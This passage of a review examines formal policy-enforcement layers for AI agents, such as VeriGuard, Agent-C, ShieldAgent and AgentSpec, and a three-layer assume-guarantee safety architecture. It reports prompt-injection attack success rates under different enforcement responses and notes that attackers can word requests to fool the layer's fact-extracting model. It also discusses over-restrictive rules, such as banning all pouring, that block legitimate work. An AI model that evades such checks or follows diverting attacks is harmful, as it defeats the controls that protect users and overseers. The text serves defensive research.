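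The information claim is an assumption here. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data, but an employee might cancel an order between the check and the tool call. Some rules also require the customer's explicit approval, which the agent records by calling a tool. If the model mistakes "let me think about it" for a yes, it can record an approval the customer never gave, and the solver will accept it. The execution claim holds only for tool calls. The rules do not cover what the model writes to the customer, so an agent that cannot issue a refund could still promise one.

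### VeriGuard and the proved policy function

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, do most of the checking before deployment. A language model turns a written request into a policy function, which is a short Python program that allows or denies an action. The model also writes conditions for the function to meet. A further step looks for ambiguities and asks the user to resolve them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. After automatic tests, a program verifier tries to prove a statement of this form:

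{preconditions} policy function {postconditions}

A successful proof shows that if the preconditions hold when the function starts, the postconditions will hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error and the model revises the function or the conditions, so a later proof can succeed because the model has weakened the conditions. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person checking that the conditions express what the user meant.

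While the agent runs, another language model reads its data and fills in the function's arguments. The proof supports the selection claim but, like the proofs for robots, takes these inputs as given. For example, if the model misreads a nurse's role as "doctor", the function may allow access to records restricted to doctors.

In one test, VeriGuard controlled access to the databases of an intensive care unit, and its verdict was right in every case. In another, on web tasks that some users are not allowed to perform, the version using GPT-4o caught 99 per cent of violations, but about 9 per cent of the actions it stopped were not violations. These tests measure selection and information together, because a correct verdict usually needs both a correct function and correct arguments.

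Miculicich and colleagues also used a benchmark in which attackers try to divert an agent from its task. They added VeriGuard's components one at a time, and successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed fewer tasks. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that formal verification improved security.

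The same benchmark shows how much the response to a violation matters. These are averages with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

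Ending every task would satisfy any prohibition but make the agent useless. Asking for a new plan without blocking anything leaves compliance to the agent. The last response works best because it enforces the prohibition and still lets the model look for a compliant option, though the model may not find one.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language that also lets the layer take actions itself. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. One rule applies before a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so prompts the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, prompt the language model to reconsider, or carry out a predefined action. The shop's layer could use a predefined action to forward the safety report itself, as long as it recognised the report.

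### Translating the policy

Kamath and colleagues' examples show how easily a formal rule can differ from the policy it translates. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formal rule accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card", so it would accept somebody else's gift card unless another check prevented this. For identifying customers, the policy accepts either an email address or a name and postcode, but the printed rule accepts only an email address, so it would turn away some legitimate customers. The rules may have been simplified for print, but the theorem would hold for both as written.

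Language models make similar mistakes when they write rules. Wang and colleagues first tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot. The rules eliminated dangerous actions in all ten hazard categories, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. They then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. When asked to prevent harmful pouring, it banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. For an agent that runs programs, some of its rules protected only the files named in the examples. They report that o1's rules for the household robot stopped 95.56 per cent of risky cases but had a recall of 70.96 per cent. Recall normally means the share of risky cases caught, so the two figures conflict.

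*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from whole documents, such as a company handbook or the EU's AI Act. GPT-4o extracts individual policies and rewrites them as temporal-logic rules built from yes-or-no statements. It then splits vague rules, merges duplicates and repeats the process, and experts may correct the result. At each action, models and other tools decide which statements are true, and a program checks the rules.

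However, the final verdict depends on a weight that ShieldAgent learns for each rule. Suppose an action breaks a rule of weight 2, while not acting breaks a rule of weight 3. ShieldAgent's formula gives acting a probability of 0.73 and not acting 0.27, so with a threshold of zero it allows the action. A negative threshold would also allow an action that breaks a rule of low weight, even if not acting breaks no rule. This design tolerates badly extracted rules, but it no longer guarantees that the layer picks a compliant option whenever there is one.

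In tests, ShieldAgent identified 90.1 per cent of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of safe behaviour. When it supervised a web agent, compliance among successfully completed tasks rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent on the software site GitLab and from 67.9 to 80.5 per cent on a map site. These results show that the whole system improved, but they do not establish any of the four claims.

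Newer systems try to limit the language model's role in the translation or to check its output. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) use one model process to write rules and another to criticise them, and a conventional program then enforces the result. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that uses a language model in only one of its four stages. The checks it produces run in microseconds without a model. A competing system that has a model judge each important action made 347 extra model calls in 250 simulated airline conversations and lengthened them by 74 per cent on average.

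A solver cannot use common sense to repair a bad translation. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists errors that can produce a wrong verdict, including dropping the word "every", inventing a premise, and writing "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes checking that each written requirement has at least one formal rule, then looking for contradictions and surprising permissions. The gift-card rule would pass the first check because it exists, even though it is too loose. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends, among other tests, scenarios written independently by other people. One in which a customer asks for a refund to a stranger's gift card would expose the fault.

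Attackers can also target the layer itself, for instance by wording a request so that the model extracting the facts misreads it.

### The argument for three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer can make an agent safe, however well engineers build it. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. They assign its safety to three layers:

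- The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent and the rules before the robot observes anything. It might reject a plan that takes a running camera into a bathroom.
- The operational layer checks the state of the environment. It might find that one room is closed for a medical procedure.
- The functional layer checks physical movement while it happens. It might limit the force of the robot's arm as it hands over a glass.

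A check can use only the information available when it runs. Two runs can have the same plan, but the room is open in one and closed in the other. A check made before any observation must return the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Two runs can also have the same plan and the same surroundings, but in one the robot bumps into a resident. No check made before the movement can tell them apart. Each layer assumes what the previous one guarantees, as in other assume-guarantee proofs.

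Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities that the three guarantees hold. Then:

Probability(all three hold) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

If the three layers' guarantees hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, all three hold together with probability at least 0.94. This is because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities, 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.06, whether or not the failures are independent. The probability that all three hold is exactly 0.94 if the failures never coincide, about 0.941 if they are independent, and 0.97 if they overlap as much as possible.

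Bensalem and colleagues use lower figures for the care robot, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a bound of 0.77. If the middle figure fell to 0.75, raising the other two to 0.99 would raise the bound to only 0.73. They call these figures illustrative.

The formula they offer as a tighter lower bound, which adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, is actually an upper bound. It counts a run in which all three layers fail as safe, because it subtracts three single failures from 1 and adds back three pairs. In their example it gives 0.830, while the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826. A verifier should use the simple sum, or multiply the probability that the first guarantee holds by the probability that each later one holds given that the earlier ones do. That product is exact, but its factors are harder to estimate.

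All these probabilities are hard to estimate for a language-model agent. Each step depends on the earlier text, so the steps of a run are not independent samples. One model may also serve several layers and fail in all of them at once. Bensalem and colleagues say no existing statistical method handles all these difficulties together.

### Whether fewer layers could be enough

Bensalem and colleagues claim to prove that a design needs at least three independently certified stages. Under their proposition, any design with fewer either violates one of their requirements or "implicitly reconstruct[s]" the three stages inside one component. A single program that checks the plan, then the room and then the movement therefore counts as three layers with hidden boundaries. The proof shows that the checks must happen at different times, but not that they need separate components. The case for separate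 components is that an auditor can measure the reliability of each one.

The requirement that the check on intent and policy use only information available before any observation of the world is also too strict for many policies. Bensalem and colleagues class Agent-C as such a check, but Agent-C has to look up who owns an order and how the customer paid. They object that a later check may come after the agent has begun to act, and that physical actions often cannot be undone. But an agent can look up an order without changing it, and the layer can then check both the policy and the order's current state before any money moves. The lookup needs its own earlier check, since reading a stranger's order already breaks a rule. The number of checks for such an agent therefore depends on the number of tool calls.

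The proof also assumes that a movement can go wrong even when the surroundings are suitable. An agent that only edits a database does not move, so the functional layer has nothing to check. Three stages work well for a care robot, but a refund agent may need only one component that checks every call as the facts about it become available.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that training an agent to be safe and adding layers complement each other, and that training alone is unlikely to satisfy certifiers, though they leave the question open. They also argue that language models and sensors are too unpredictable for a yes-or-no guarantee to cover a whole system. A proof like Agent-C's is compatible with this because it covers one component under stated assumptions. Bensalem and colleagues accept that three checks in sequence may be too slow for fast control, and limit their proposal to agents that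 plan over longer periods than the checks take.

They also concede that a layer that blocks everything could be certified. They cite VeriGuard's results as a sign that safety and usefulness can coexist in practice, but no theory yet describes the trade-off within their framework.
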